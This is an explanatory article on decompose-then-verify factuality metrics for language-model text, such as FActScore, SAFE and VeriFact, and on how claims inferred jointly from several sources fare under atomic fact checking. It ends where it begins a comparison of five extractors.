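# Splitting text into atomic facts before checking support, and what happens to claims inferred from several sources

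## How a text is split into atomic facts and checked

Decompose-then-verify is a method for measuring how much of a text written by a large language model is supported by a trusted source. A program breaks the text into short statements and looks up evidence for each one, then a model decides whether the evidence supports it. The output is usually a percentage. The method exists because language models write fluent prose that contains false statements, called hallucinations, and checking it by hand is slow and expensive. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later checkers follow, and Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) still call it the dominant approach for long texts in *TriQua*.

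An atomic fact is a short statement, split off from a text, that should carry one piece of information. The decomposer is the model or program that splits the text into atomic facts, a step called decomposition. The verifier is the model that decides whether given evidence supports a claim. Factual precision is the share of a text's atomic facts that the evidence supports.

Researchers developed the method on biographies, where one encyclopedia article can confirm or refute almost every statement. They now apply it to long answers of all kinds, including answers that draw a conclusion from several documents. The details of each stage determine whether the splitting preserves such a conclusion and whether the verifier receives the evidence behind it.

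### Why checkers split text at all

A sentence is too large a unit to judge as simply supported or unsupported. Min and colleagues found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Some earlier researchers added a third label, partial support, which Min and colleagues consider subjective and prone to disagreement between annotators. Others accepted a text only if the source supported every piece of it, so a text with one error was treated the same as one that was mostly invented. In Min and colleagues' example, the source supports 66.7% of the facts in one short biography and 10.0% in another, but both score zero under this rule.

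Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that splitting also lets a checker show which part of a sentence departs from the source and look for evidence for each part separately.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Min and colleagues' data include a sentence from a biography of the singer and actress Ylona Garcia. It is about her appearances in various TV shows and lists *ASAP* (with its full title in brackets), *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.

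The first step, splitting the sentence, yields eight atomic facts: that Garcia has appeared in various TV shows, that she has appeared in each of the three (three facts), that each of the three is a TV show (three more), and what the letters ASAP stand for. According to Lage and Ostermann's *OpenFActScore* (2025), the automatic version of FActScore uses simple rules to cut the text into sentences, then sends each sentence to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, along with worked examples of good splits. A keyword search picks examples that resemble the sentence. The examples seem to matter more than the instruction, since Wanner and colleagues got nearly the same splits when they paired two differently worded instructions with the same examples.

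The next step is decontextualisation, which means rewriting an atomic fact so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. For example, "She has appeared in ASAP" becomes "Ylona Garcia has appeared in ASAP". FActScore skips this step, but unresolved pronouns such as "she" or "his" do little harm there because it checks every fact in a biography against its subject's Wikipedia article.

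FActScore then searches the topic's Wikipedia article for evidence, using the topic's name joined to the atomic fact as the query. It takes the five best-matching passages, each at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

To check a fact, the program puts those passages in front of it, adds the question "True or False?", and records whichever of the two words the verifier produces first. One variant also hides the words of the fact one at a time and estimates from a text corpus how likely each hidden word is. It accepts the fact only if the average likelihood is high enough and the verifier also produced "True".

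Aggregation combines the separate verdicts into one result. Human annotators found support for four of the eight facts about Garcia, so the sentence scores 50%. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, instead prompts the model to reject the whole claim if even one component is contradicted or unsupported by the document, so the Garcia sentence would be rejected.

### What FActScore measures

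For a single text, the definition is

f(y) = (1/|A|) × (the number of facts in A that C supports)

Here y is a language model M's response to a prompt, A is the list of atomic facts in y, |A| is its length, and C is the knowledge source. The FActScore of M is the average of f(y) over the prompts that M did not refuse to answer.

This score measures only precision. A model that writes three safe facts can outscore one that writes forty facts with a few errors, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts next to the score. The score also measures whether a fact is supported, which is different from whether it is true. They searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and found support for three outside Wikipedia.

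C in the formula stands for the whole source. The definition doesn't require a single passage to support a fact on its own, so a fact that follows from two distant articles would count as supported. In the implementation, however, the verifier uses only five passages from one article.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether C supports a fact is beyond debate, every atomic fact carries equal weight, and the pieces of information in C neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia so that these assumptions would hold reasonably well. Biographies consist mostly of objective and specific statements, which helps satisfy the first assumption, and they let the researchers vary nationality, profession and fame. Wikipedia covers people well and is fairly consistent internally, which helps satisfy the third.

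Neither choice does much to fix the equal weighting of facts. "ASAP is a TV show" counts as much as a date of birth would, and a decomposer that splits text finely produces many facts like it.

The first assumption does not always hold either, even for biographies. Where two annotators disagreed about a fact, Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the cases to the fact being open to debate. In 16% of the disagreements, Wikipedia did not state the fact but made it highly likely. One example was the claim that the cricketer Jack Leach had joined the England Test team "since" some earlier event, when it was clear that he was a member but not when he had become one. Annotators agreed on about 91% of labels overall, so these cases are rare in biographies. They would presumably be more common in texts that reason from their sources, and Min and colleagues say that the metric does not suit nuanced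 or debatable facts, or sources that often conflict.

### The 2023 human study

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia articles, spread evenly over 20 combinations of fame and nationality. They generated a biography of each person with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT split the biographies into atomic facts, and annotators corrected the results. A second group, freelancers with fact-checking experience, then used English Wikipedia to label each fact "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". The work cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled each fact in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

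The resulting scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. Newer models have long replaced all three systems, but the procedure is still used. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a study of answers about video and audio, Gemini-3-Pro drafted the atomic facts and two annotators revised them, much as in 2023.

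The "irrelevant" label covers two situations. In the first, a sentence has nothing to do with the request, as when PerplexityAI copied search results about the wrong person. In the second, a fact depends on an earlier one that turned out to be unsupported. For example, annotators found no support for Garcia's appearance in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, so they marked "Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show" irrelevant, although it is true. They marked "ASAP is a TV show" supported because they had found support for her appearance in *ASAP*.

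Irrelevant facts lower a text's score. Of ChatGPT's output, 50.0% was supported, 27.5% was not supported, 8.3% was irrelevant, and the rest was refusals. The published score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by the sum of those three percentages. Leaving irrelevant facts out of the sum would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

The annotators also followed instructions that have no counterpart in the automatic verifier. They had to interpret each fact in the context of its original sentence. If a sentence claimed that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at the Sorbonne, then "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" counted as supported only if she was there when she won. They could use all of Wikipedia. For each supported fact, they clicked one sentence that supported it, or, if no single sentence was enough, they could click the title of a section or article instead.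 A fact that needed several sentences to support it could therefore be marked as supported, though under the instructions this was an exception.

FActScore's automatic verifier receives each fact on its own and chooses between two answers. For each of the three systems, the best variant's total was still within two percentage points of the human total, partly because errors cancelled out. ChatGPT, used as the verifier, judged individual facts better than a smaller open model did, but its totals for InstructGPT and for ChatGPT itself were worse because its mistakes leaned towards "supported".

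Lage and Ostermann later replaced both the decomposer and the verifier with open models. Across ten language models, the new scores correlated with the old ones at over 0.99, but GPT-4's score dropped from 73.1% to 50.1%. Rankings seem to carry over between pipelines much better than absolute scores. Because both components changed at once, it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop, though Wanner and colleagues have shown that changing the splitting method alone can change the score.

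### How SAFE differs

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), introduced by Wei and colleagues in 2024, extends the same approach from Wikipedia to the open web. Several later papers that reuse or test SAFE agree on its steps. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE splits text with FActScore's prompt, adding only a brief task description. *FactBench* (2024), a benchmark that uses SAFE as a baseline, also describes the splitting component as the same as FActScore's. SAFE therefore inherits the prompt's weaknesses. For example, *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the prompt can lose a causal link between two statements.

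The differences start after the split. SAFE uses one language model call per fact to rewrite it so that it stands alone. It needs this step because it searches the web instead of checking a fixed article, and a search for "His notable film credits include The Game" doesn't specify whose credits are meant. A second call decides whether the fact is relevant to the user's question. SAFE then sends Google five queries for each remaining fact and labels the fact based on the results. The extra calls make the process slow. Song and colleagues put the processing time at 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4 when nothing runs in parallel.

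SAFE's relevance filter changes what the score measures, because it discards irrelevant facts before they are checked, whereas in FActScore's human study such facts lowered the score. Song and colleagues ran the filter on 211 claims from five texts. It removed 11% of them, and 58% of the removed claims (about 13) were in fact relevant, including the construction date of Castello Maniace in Sicily, which came from an answer to a question about beautiful castles. The other removals were tautologies or sentences that claimed nothing. The test is small and was run by the makers of a rival metric, but it shows that the filter can remove a checkable claim before anyone looks for evidence.

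Search results can also cause errors. SAFE judges facts from the snippets Google displays, which are short and lack the surrounding text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. The example is part of a comparison between SAFE and the paper's own checker, which issues one query per fact and agreed with human annotators more often.

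SAFE also tries to account for answers that are too short, which FActScore does not. Its score, F1@K, combines precision (P) with a simple form of recall (R). If S is the number of supported facts in a text and K is the number a full answer should contain, R is S/K, capped at 1. The score is 2PR/(P + R), or zero when the text has no supported facts. Song and colleagues, who adopted the measure, set K to the median number of facts in the answers for a given domain. On one set of short questions, they found support for 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's, but GPT-4o made fewer claims and scored lower.

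### What makes a good split

A percentage of supported facts is only as reliable as the list of facts it is calculated from. Wanner and colleagues describe the quality of that list with three properties, which they illustrate with an invented sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic.

Atomicity is how finely the decomposer has split the text. "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" has low atomicity because it combines two claims, one about his nationality and one about his profession, that could be true or false separately.

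Coherence means that every atomic fact follows from the original text. If a text describes Charles Babbage as French, the fact "Charles Babbage was French" is coherent even though the real Babbage was English, because checking truth is left to the verifier. "Charles Babbage was a dancer" is incoherent because nothing in the text supports it. One decomposer that relied on grammatical parsing took a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees and produced the claim that "the bachelor" possessed a master's degree.

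Coverage means that the atomic facts together capture every checkable claim in the text. A list containing only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" has low coverage. It omits the false claim about his nationality, so the verifier never checks that claim and the text appears more accurate than it is. FActScore assumes both coherence and coverage. Wanner and colleagues note that when either fails, the metric attributes the decomposer's error to the model that wrote the text.

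*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) keeps coverage as a criterion, calls coherence "entailment", and replaces atomicity with decontextualisation, which it measures by how much missing context changes the verdict.

Leaving atomicity out is understandable, because there is no agreement on where splitting should stop. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, call the definition of "atomic" a long-standing point of contention. They define an atomic claim as one that cannot be divided further without loss of meaning, keeps enough information to avoid ambiguity, is worth verifying, and makes sense out of context. The first two requirements conflict whenever a qualification matters. CLATTER's prompt defines an atomic proposition as one that cannot be broken into smaller units with distinct truth values,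 but its worked example splits "paint chipped doors" into propositions that include the incorrect "the doors are paint".

Practice varies as much as the definitions do. None of the six decomposers that Wanner and colleagues examined divided Alfred Hitchcock's date of death into day, month and year, which would be the logical end point of splitting but of little use to most readers. FActScore's prompt contains an example in which a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes a series of facts, each repeating the previous one with a phrase added, until the last includes both NASA and the year 1963. If only the year were wrong, every fact but the last would still count as supported. FActScore's human annotators split InstructGPT's facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

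Some designers vary how finely they split by the kind of text. The prompts in *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical answers, divide a consumer-health sentence about three side effects into three facts, but keep most sentences of a clinical case description whole, including causal chains. The prompt in *DecMetrics* (2025) leaves the stopping point to the model, with the instruction to return a claim unchanged if it is "simple". Song and colleagues abandoned atomicity as a goal and instead extract single events or states with all the modifiers they need. Their example of a claim that is hard to split is that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct and keeping it out of political disputes.

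In *TriQua*, Liu and colleagues compare three ways to represent the statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. A checker that uses subject-relation-object triples splits it into three facts, one of which gives the population without the date or the exclusion. Song and colleagues' method keeps the statement as a single fact, so if the year were wrong, the population figure would be rejected too. Liu and colleagues' own system stores the population as a core fact with the date and the exclusion attached, retrieves evidence for the whole statement, and scores each part separately.

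## What it means for a claim to follow only from several sources

Many texts draw conclusions from more than one source. Suppose a report compares two factories. Plant A cost $40m according to source 1, and plant B cost $52m according to source 2. The report states both costs and concludes that plant B cost 30% more. The conclusion is correct, because 52 divided by 40 is 1.3, but it appears in neither source, and nobody could work it out from one source alone.

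The conclusion is an inferential claim: no single source states or entails it, but it follows from two or more sources together. In the strict sense, a source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is true. Dataset builders often use a looser sense. Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, accepted a statement if it definitely or very probably fitted the evidence, because they also wanted to capture what readers assume from general knowledge. *AttributionBench* (2024), a benchmark for checking citations, is stricter. Its prompt tells the model to lean towards rejecting a claim whose support takes significant interpretation, so a conclusion can pass the looser standard and fail this one.

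### Paraphrases, conjunctions and stated relations

When a sentence cites two sources, both may contain the same fact and either may be enough on its own, so two citations do not show that the writer inferred anything. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for answers with citations. They chose not to require the smallest possible set of citations, because writers often cite redundant sources to add credibility.

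A claim that only paraphrases or reverses a statement from one source still has single-source support. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, a benchmark of spatial reasoning about images and video, Zhang and Lu (2026) needed claims that depend on two separate facts, so they did not count a paraphrase or inverse of the first fact as the second. For example, "B is to the right of A" only restates "A is to the left of B".

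A conjunction is hard to tell apart from an inference because it also needs every source. No single source entails "plant A cost $40m and plant B cost $52m", but the sentence splits into two facts that each have their own source, and nothing else remains to check. Many answers that draw on several sources are conjunctions. For example, one question in Gao and colleagues' benchmark asks which films Gong Li has appeared in, and the answer lists films, each with its own citation.

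The definition of an inferential claim therefore has to apply to facts after splitting. Logic alone cannot separate an inference from a conjunction of separately sourced facts, because an inference can be rewritten as an odd-looking conjunction. For example, Source 1 entails "if plant B cost $52m, then it cost 30% more than plant A", and Source 2 entails "plant B cost $52m, or it cost 30% more than plant A". Together, these statements are equivalent to the 30% conclusion. No sensible decomposer would split the conclusion that way, so the test should be whether each ordinary part of a sentence has a source.

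A stated relation is a causal, temporal, conditional or comparative link that a text asserts between its own statements. In another of Gao and colleagues' examples, the answer says that the United States declared independence in July 1776 and that the Treaty of Paris was "later" signed in September 1783. The word "later" is a stated relation. Whether it is also an inferential claim depends on the sources. A history book that says the treaty came after the declaration is enough to support it. If one source has only the first date and another has only the second, the claim is inferential because it follows only from comparing the two dates.

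### Single-source and joint support

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the sources and c an atomic fact, and let "⊨" mean "entails". Then

single-source support: sᵢ ⊨ c for at least one i

joint support: {s₁, …, sₙ} ⊨ c

An inferential claim is supported by several sources together but by none of them alone. Under strict entailment, a claim supported by one source is also supported by any set of sources that includes it, because adding sources cannot invalidate a proof. This isn't guaranteed under the looser standard, which only requires that the sources make the claim very likely. For example, a report that plant B cost $52m makes that figure very likely, but it no longer is once a second report describes a cost overrun.

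Evaluators use both definitions. Gao and colleagues join all the passages cited for a statement and ask a model whether the combined text entails it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores a claim against each of its cited sources separately. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a family of small verifier models, also checks each document separately and accepts a claim if any one document supports it.

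*MiniCheck* calls a claim "atomic enough" if a single document can validate it, and reports no need to combine documents in any of the ten datasets studied. This suggests that inferential claims were rare in the data, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because in at least one dataset, ExpertQA, each label was based on all the cited or retrieved documents joined together, so several sources counted as one document.

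Whether a claim needs several sources also depends on the size of each source. If one newspaper article reports both plants' costs, the article entails the 30% conclusion and the claim has single-source support. If a checker splits that article and the two costs appear in different passages, no single passage entails the conclusion. FActScore retrieves short passages, and those in Gao and colleagues' benchmark are only 100 words long, so a claim that rests on one long document can still need joint support in practice.

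Lai and colleagues used photo captions to test whether a checker could judge a claim against each source separately and then combine the verdicts. Each of their 10,000 items contains a short statement and four captions of the same photograph, written by different people. Together, the captions may entail the statement, contradict it or leave it open. For 1,000 of the items, annotators also judged the statement against each caption separately.

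In 21.8% of those items, none of the four separate labels matched the label for the whole set. In one example, the captions describe football players in a stadium, a player facing off against two others, a player in a red shirt, and a defensive player waiting for the snap. Annotators thought the four captions together established that "the team" was waiting, although no caption did so alone.

A majority vote over the four separate labels gave the right joint label for 34.6% of items. A rule that compared the numbers of entailments and contradictions reached 41.7%, about the score from always answering "contradiction" on the training items. The separate labels came from people, so a more accurate verifier would not fix this. The captions describe everyday scenes and many of the inferences are loose, but the result shows that separate verdicts can lack the information needed to recover the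 joint one.

### The premise-removal test

A claim needs a particular source if it no longer follows when that source is removed. The 30% figure needs both sources, because only source 1 gives plant A's cost and only source 2 gives plant B's. Zhang and Lu apply a check of this kind to their two-fact claims, testing whether the recorded justification still holds when either fact is removed.

The test can give the wrong result when sources overlap. If a third source repeats plant B's cost, the conclusion still follows without source 2, even though it depends on combining two costs. The solution is to discard redundant sources until the inference needs all that remain. Testing each original source alone is also necessary, in case one states the conclusion outright.

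Sources can overlap even when they are written so that a claim needs all of them. To make training data, *MiniCheck*'s developers asked GPT-4 to write two sentences for each atomic fact in a claim that would support the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then turned the sentences into a document and wrote further versions with one sentence left out. According to an automatic check, 53% of these shortened documents still supported the claim, and the developers discarded them. A claim can keep its support after a premise is removed, so a tester has to check again after each removal.

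Gao and colleagues instead use removal to find irrelevant citations. They count a citation as irrelevant only if it cannot support the statement alone and the remaining citations still support the statement. The first condition keeps a source that duplicates another from being flagged, and the second does the same for a source that supplies a necessary premise, such as plant A's cost.

### Kinds of inferential claim

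Arithmetic conclusions combine figures from different sources into sums, differences, ratios or percentages. They are deductive because the figures determine the answer, but deciding whether the figures are comparable takes judgement. If source 1 leaves out the price of the land, or if the plants opened 20 years apart and neither figure allows for inflation, then the 30% is calculated correctly but is a poor comparison of the plants. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports written by AI systems, lets its judge model accept joint evidence as support for a claim, but requires it to preserve dates, scale and denominators and not to infer missing premises.

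A comparison such as "plant B cost more than plant A" is also deductive, but its premises can be vaguer. It follows if plant A cost "under $45m" and plant B cost "over $50m". A superlative requires much more information, because to establish that plant B is the most expensive in the country, a checker needs to know about every other plant there.

Chained relations link facts through a shared element. If A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C. Zhang and Lu's benchmark has 1,212 pairs of claims that rest on two-fact chains like this, with one true and one false claim in each pair. The inference is deductive because "left of" is transitive, meaning it carries over from one link to the next. "Earlier than" and "ancestor of" are transitive too, but "next to" is not. Both facts must use the same frame of reference, since an object on the left in one camera view may be on the right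 in another.

Counts and generalisations can depend on thousands of sources. *Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) studies claims in summaries that a language model writes from large sets of database records, such as restaurant reviews. The amount of evidence needed depends on the quantifier and often differs between proving a claim and refuting it. The table applies the paper's analysis to typical claims about a restaurant, assuming the total number of reviews is known.

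| Claim | Reviews needed to prove it | Reviews needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some reviewers enjoy the chicken salad | One | All |
| No review mentions vegan options | All | One |
| At least two reviews complain about the service | Two | Nearly all |
| Most reviews are positive | Just over half | At least half |

By this analysis, "some reviewers enjoy the chicken salad" is not an inferential claim if one review is enough to prove it. "Most reviews are positive" is inferential, but the premise-removal test may not detect it. If 60 of 100 reviews are positive, no single review proves the claim, and the claim still holds after any one review is removed. A tester can see that it needs many sources only after cutting the set down to 51 positive reviews, while keeping the information that there are 100 in total.

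Lee and colleagues also cover rankings ("this branch has the best service") and nested claims, such as "All McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service", which is true only if every location has at least two such complaints. Their system has a language model split the summary into claims and translate each claim into a database query. The model then answers a small question about each record, such as whether a review complains about the service, and ordinary code does the counting, grouping and ranking.

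On 32 claims about restaurant reviews and customer support messages, the system reached an F1 of 0.94, and the best competing method reached 0.83. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses. The test is small, but it covers claims that a checker looking for one matching passage could not settle.

Counting is deductive once every record has a label and the set of records is complete. Labelling takes judgement, since someone has to decide whether a lukewarm review is positive. The set must be complete because a claim about all reviews can't be proved if some are missing. To save money, Lee and colleagues' system can accept an "all" claim after reading a random sample, if the sample gives statistical confidence that nearly every record fits. The claim is then inductive, like a general statement about hospitals based on studies of five.

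Causal conclusions depend most heavily on judgement. In *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) wrote rules for chaining causal links. For example, if a vaccine causes an immune response and the immune response prevents infection, then the vaccine prevents infection. They assume that causation is transitive, which they acknowledge is debated. Such a chain can go wrong. If a kitchen fire sets off the sprinklers and the sprinklers prevent the building from burning down, the same rule implies that the fire prevented the building from burning down.

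A causal chain may also need a link that is not explicit in the evidence. In one of Rebboud and colleagues' examples, the claim is that match-fixing ended a sumo wrestler's career. According to the evidence, he had to retire after an investigation found him guilty of match-fixing. To connect the two, their method adds the premise that the match-fixing caused the investigation. They tried a language model as one way of finding such links between claims and evidence, and it handled 33 of 40 samples correctly. A verdict reached this way rests on the model's general knowledge as well as on the sources.

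People often disagree about conclusions that need judgement. The three researchers who labelled a sample of *MiniCheck*'s two-sentence training data reached only moderate agreement. One claim was that a woman "later married James Ballard in Spean Bridge", but the document placed the couple in that town only after the wedding. In Lai and colleagues' data, about four in five annotators agreed with the final label when the captions entailed the statement, but only about two in five did when the captions neither entailed nor contradicted it. A plausible conclusion that goes slightly beyond the evidence belongs in the second group, where human labels are least reliable.

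### A short claim can need several premises

The claim "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A" is an atomic fact by the usual standard, because it makes a single comparison that a decomposer could not usefully divide. But checking it takes two premises, the cost of plant A and the cost of plant B.

The word "atomic" can therefore describe either a claim's wording or the evidence it needs. Wanner and colleagues define it by wording, while Zhang and Lu call a claim atomic if one independent fact is enough to decide it. By Zhang and Lu's definition, the 30% conclusion is not atomic. Conversely, a sentence that makes two claims may need only one source. For example, one biography can settle both claims in "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician".

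Splitting the claim about the plants more finely does not help, because even the weaker statement "plant B cost more than plant A" needs both costs. The decomposer could replace the conclusion with the two costs, but that would remove the report's claim.

### Scoring the two plants

A decomposer that keeps everything in the report produces three atomic facts: plant A cost $40m, plant B cost $52m, and plant B cost 30% more than plant A. Factual precision then depends on how the third fact is handled. The table's last column shows the same report with a wrong conclusion, "50% more", which would be correct only if plant B had cost $60m.

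| Treatment of the conclusion | Score with "30% more" | Score with "50% more" |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and checked against both sources together | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Kept and checked source by source | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Dropped | 2/2 | 2/2 |

Only the joint check distinguishes the good report from the bad one. Checking source by source rejects the conclusion in both reports and gives each 67%, even though one writer calculated correctly. Dropping the conclusion gives both reports 100%, which avoids wrongly rejecting the correct inference but also misses the incorrect one.

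Keeping or dropping one conclusion changes the total score less as a text gets longer. If a report contains 40 supported facts and one false conclusion, it scores 40/41, or about 98%, when the decomposer keeps the conclusion and 100% when it drops it. With equal weighting, this happens even if the conclusion is why people read the report. By contrast, an all-or-nothing rule like CLATTER's fails the whole text if the verifier wrongly rejects one correct conclusion.

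### The argument for checking facts one at a time

The reasoning behind atomic checking has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A text is true if all its atomic facts are true.
2. A verifier can check each atomic fact on its own.
3. Therefore, a verifier that checks every atomic fact on its own has checked the text.

The first premise holds only if the list of atomic facts covers everything the text claims. In the "50% more" report, both costs are correct but the report is still wrong. Words such as "because" cause the same problem. If a report says that plant B cost more because it stands on marshland, it may be true that the plant cost more and that it stands on marshland, but false that the marsh affected the cost.

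The word "therefore" can add another claim, that the stated reasons are good enough. A writer might argue that plant B cost more and must therefore be the larger plant. Plant B may be larger, but its cost does not prove it. A checker could find support for both statements and still miss the faulty inference.

The second premise is ambiguous, because "on its own" can mean without the surrounding text or with only one source at a time. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* shows the risk of removing the surrounding text. A sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations, and a decomposer extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might then find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and reject the claim, although that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. Thorough decontextualisation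 can prevent this error.

The 30% conclusion depends on both sources, however it is worded. A verifier can still judge it separately from the report's other facts while reading both sources, as FActScore's formula allows.

Defenders of atomic checking can therefore reply that a relation may itself be an atomic fact. The decomposer can list "plant B cost 30% more than plant A" next to the two costs, and "the marshy site raised plant B's cost" next to the facts about the site. The first premise then holds for any relation the decomposer keeps, though in practice decomposers lose some of them. The reply also answers most of the objection about "therefore", because the decomposer could list as a separate fact the claim that higher cost shows greater size.

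Once listed, the relation is harder for the verifier to check than either cost. A search for "plant B cost 30% more than plant A" favours passages that compare the plants, but this example has none. The verifier needs two passages that each mention only one of the plants, and neither contains the 30% figure.

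## What splitting drops and what it distorts

A decomposer can lose a relation in three ways. It may never extract the relation. It may identify the relation but discard it as unverifiable or as the writer's interpretation. Or it may keep a statement but leave out a condition, one side of a comparison, or the name of the thing the statement is about.

Suppose the report on the two factories contains this passage: "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A because it stands on marshland. On dry ground, it would have cost $45m." The table shows how each failure would affect it.

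| Failure | What reaches the verifier |
|---|---|
| Relation never extracted | "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A" and "Plant B stands on marshland", but nothing about the cause |
| Relation filtered out | The same two facts, because a filter removed "The marshland raised plant B's cost" as opinion |
| Statement kept but incomplete | "Plant B cost 30% more", or "Plant B would have cost $45m" |

Missing and filtered relations have the same effect on the score because both leave the same list of facts, and a false causal link goes unchecked. An incomplete fact causes the verifier to check a claim that the report never made. For example, a source that gives plant B's cost as $52m seems to contradict "Plant B would have cost $45m", although it is consistent with the original sentence.

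A list of separate facts can also lose the order of events. Suppose a report claims that the company bought the site after engineers had warned about the marsh, when the warning came later. The purchase and the warning both happened, so both facts pass. The MontageLie benchmark contains false stories made of rearranged true facts, which can pass when each fact is checked separately.

### Faults in 451 extracted facts

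In *VERIFACT*, Liu and colleagues counted how often SAFE's extractor makes such mistakes. They drew 14 prompts at random from FactBench, a benchmark of real user prompts, and sampled answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B. SAFE's extractor produced 451 facts, an average of 24.5 per answer, which implies about 18 answers. Four annotators with research experience in fact-checking examined every fact.

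The annotators looked for incomplete facts, which need context they don't contain, and missing facts, which are relations that the answer states but no extracted fact captures. They judged 12.68% of the 451 extracted facts incomplete (about 57) and found an average of 1.24 missing facts per answer (roughly 23 in total).

The table breaks down the incomplete facts. The remaining 5% had other problems.

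| What the fact lacks | Share of incomplete facts | Example from Liu and colleagues | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition | 51% | "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" | Only if demand for gold jewellery disappeared |
| A clear referent | 38% | "They reduce emissions" | "They" are sustainable aviation fuels |
| A comparison term | 6% | "The Intel i7 4770k is an older processor" | Older than which processor |

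The gold example comes from an answer about the gold price that considers what would happen if nobody wanted gold jewellery any more. The extracted fact leaves out this condition, so it reads like a forecast for the real market. The answer also uses the word "making" to connect a cause to its effect, but none of SAFE's facts includes that connection.

"Condition" here covers dates and attributions as well as hypothetical scenarios like the one about jewellery, so the 51% includes more than lost "if" clauses. In one of Liu and colleagues' prompts, for example, a figure for the net worth of the richest 1% of Americans counts as incomplete if the year and the source are missing.

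Splitting sometimes changes a fact's subject. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an answer states that, according to a Federal Reserve survey, the top 1% of US households hold about 39% of household wealth. One extracted fact assigns the 39% to "the households reported by" the survey rather than to the top 1%.

The count of missing facts depends on how the annotators found them. For each fact, a program marked the longest run of words shared by the fact and the answer as covered. The annotators then read the uncovered parts of the answer. They counted a missing fact wherever a part signalled a temporal relation or a contingency (a cause, reason or condition), with words such as "afterward" or "due to".

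The program cannot detect a relation that readers infer from two neighbouring sentences with no connecting word. Liu and colleagues also left out contrasts and elaborations, because the important missing facts fell mainly into the other two groups. The average of 1.24 therefore covers only clearly signalled relations in those two groups.

One highly confident annotator, or any two, could mark a fact incomplete, but marking a fact missing took a majority. The lower threshold for incomplete facts makes it less likely that a real fault is overlooked, but it also raises the 12.68% figure. The annotators agreed fairly well with the merged labels, averaging a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.73 for incomplete facts and 0.69 for missing ones. These values overstate how well the annotators agreed with each other, because each annotator's vote helped determine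 the merged label.

Liu and colleagues trace incomplete facts mostly to decontextualisation, which carries over too little context, and missing facts to the splitting itself. Better decontextualisation would therefore fix only part of the problem. It could add "if demand for jewellery disappeared" to an existing fact, but it could not restore the causal link if the splitting step had left it out.

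### How VeriFact finds and repairs the faults

Liu and colleagues built VeriFact, a checker that adds a stage to SAFE's extractor to detect and repair incomplete and missing facts. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-32B) check whether each fact is incomplete, classify the fault and give a reason. To find missing facts, the models examine the parts of the text that no extracted fact covers, much as the annotators did. A further prompt checks that no fact already captures the relation.

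Single models agreed poorly with the annotators, with an average kappa of 0.33. VeriFact therefore runs its repair step if any of the three models reports a fault. This rule caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing facts that people had marked. It also produces false alarms, which Liu and colleagues accept because a sound fact can go through repair and still be correct.

To repair an incomplete fact, a model adds as few words as possible from the original answer. In one example, a fact taken from an answer about travelling from Oakland to Boston says that the train or bus "would be a longer journey", and the repair adds "compared to flying". To repair a missing fact, the model writes a new one that states the temporal or contingency relation. In the factory example, the new fact would be "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A because it stands on marshland".

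In a later test, the repair stage reduced missing facts by 37%, from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. That is a surprisingly small cut, given that the detector found 85% of the human-marked cases. Part of the gap may come from Liu and colleagues' use of GPT-4o to count missing facts in this test, since it often disagreed with people about which relations were missing.

### A comparison of five extractors

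The same test compared VeriFact with four other extractors. FActScore and SAFE split an answer sentence by sentence, while Factcheck-GPT and VERIFY (FactBench's checker) process the whole answer at once.

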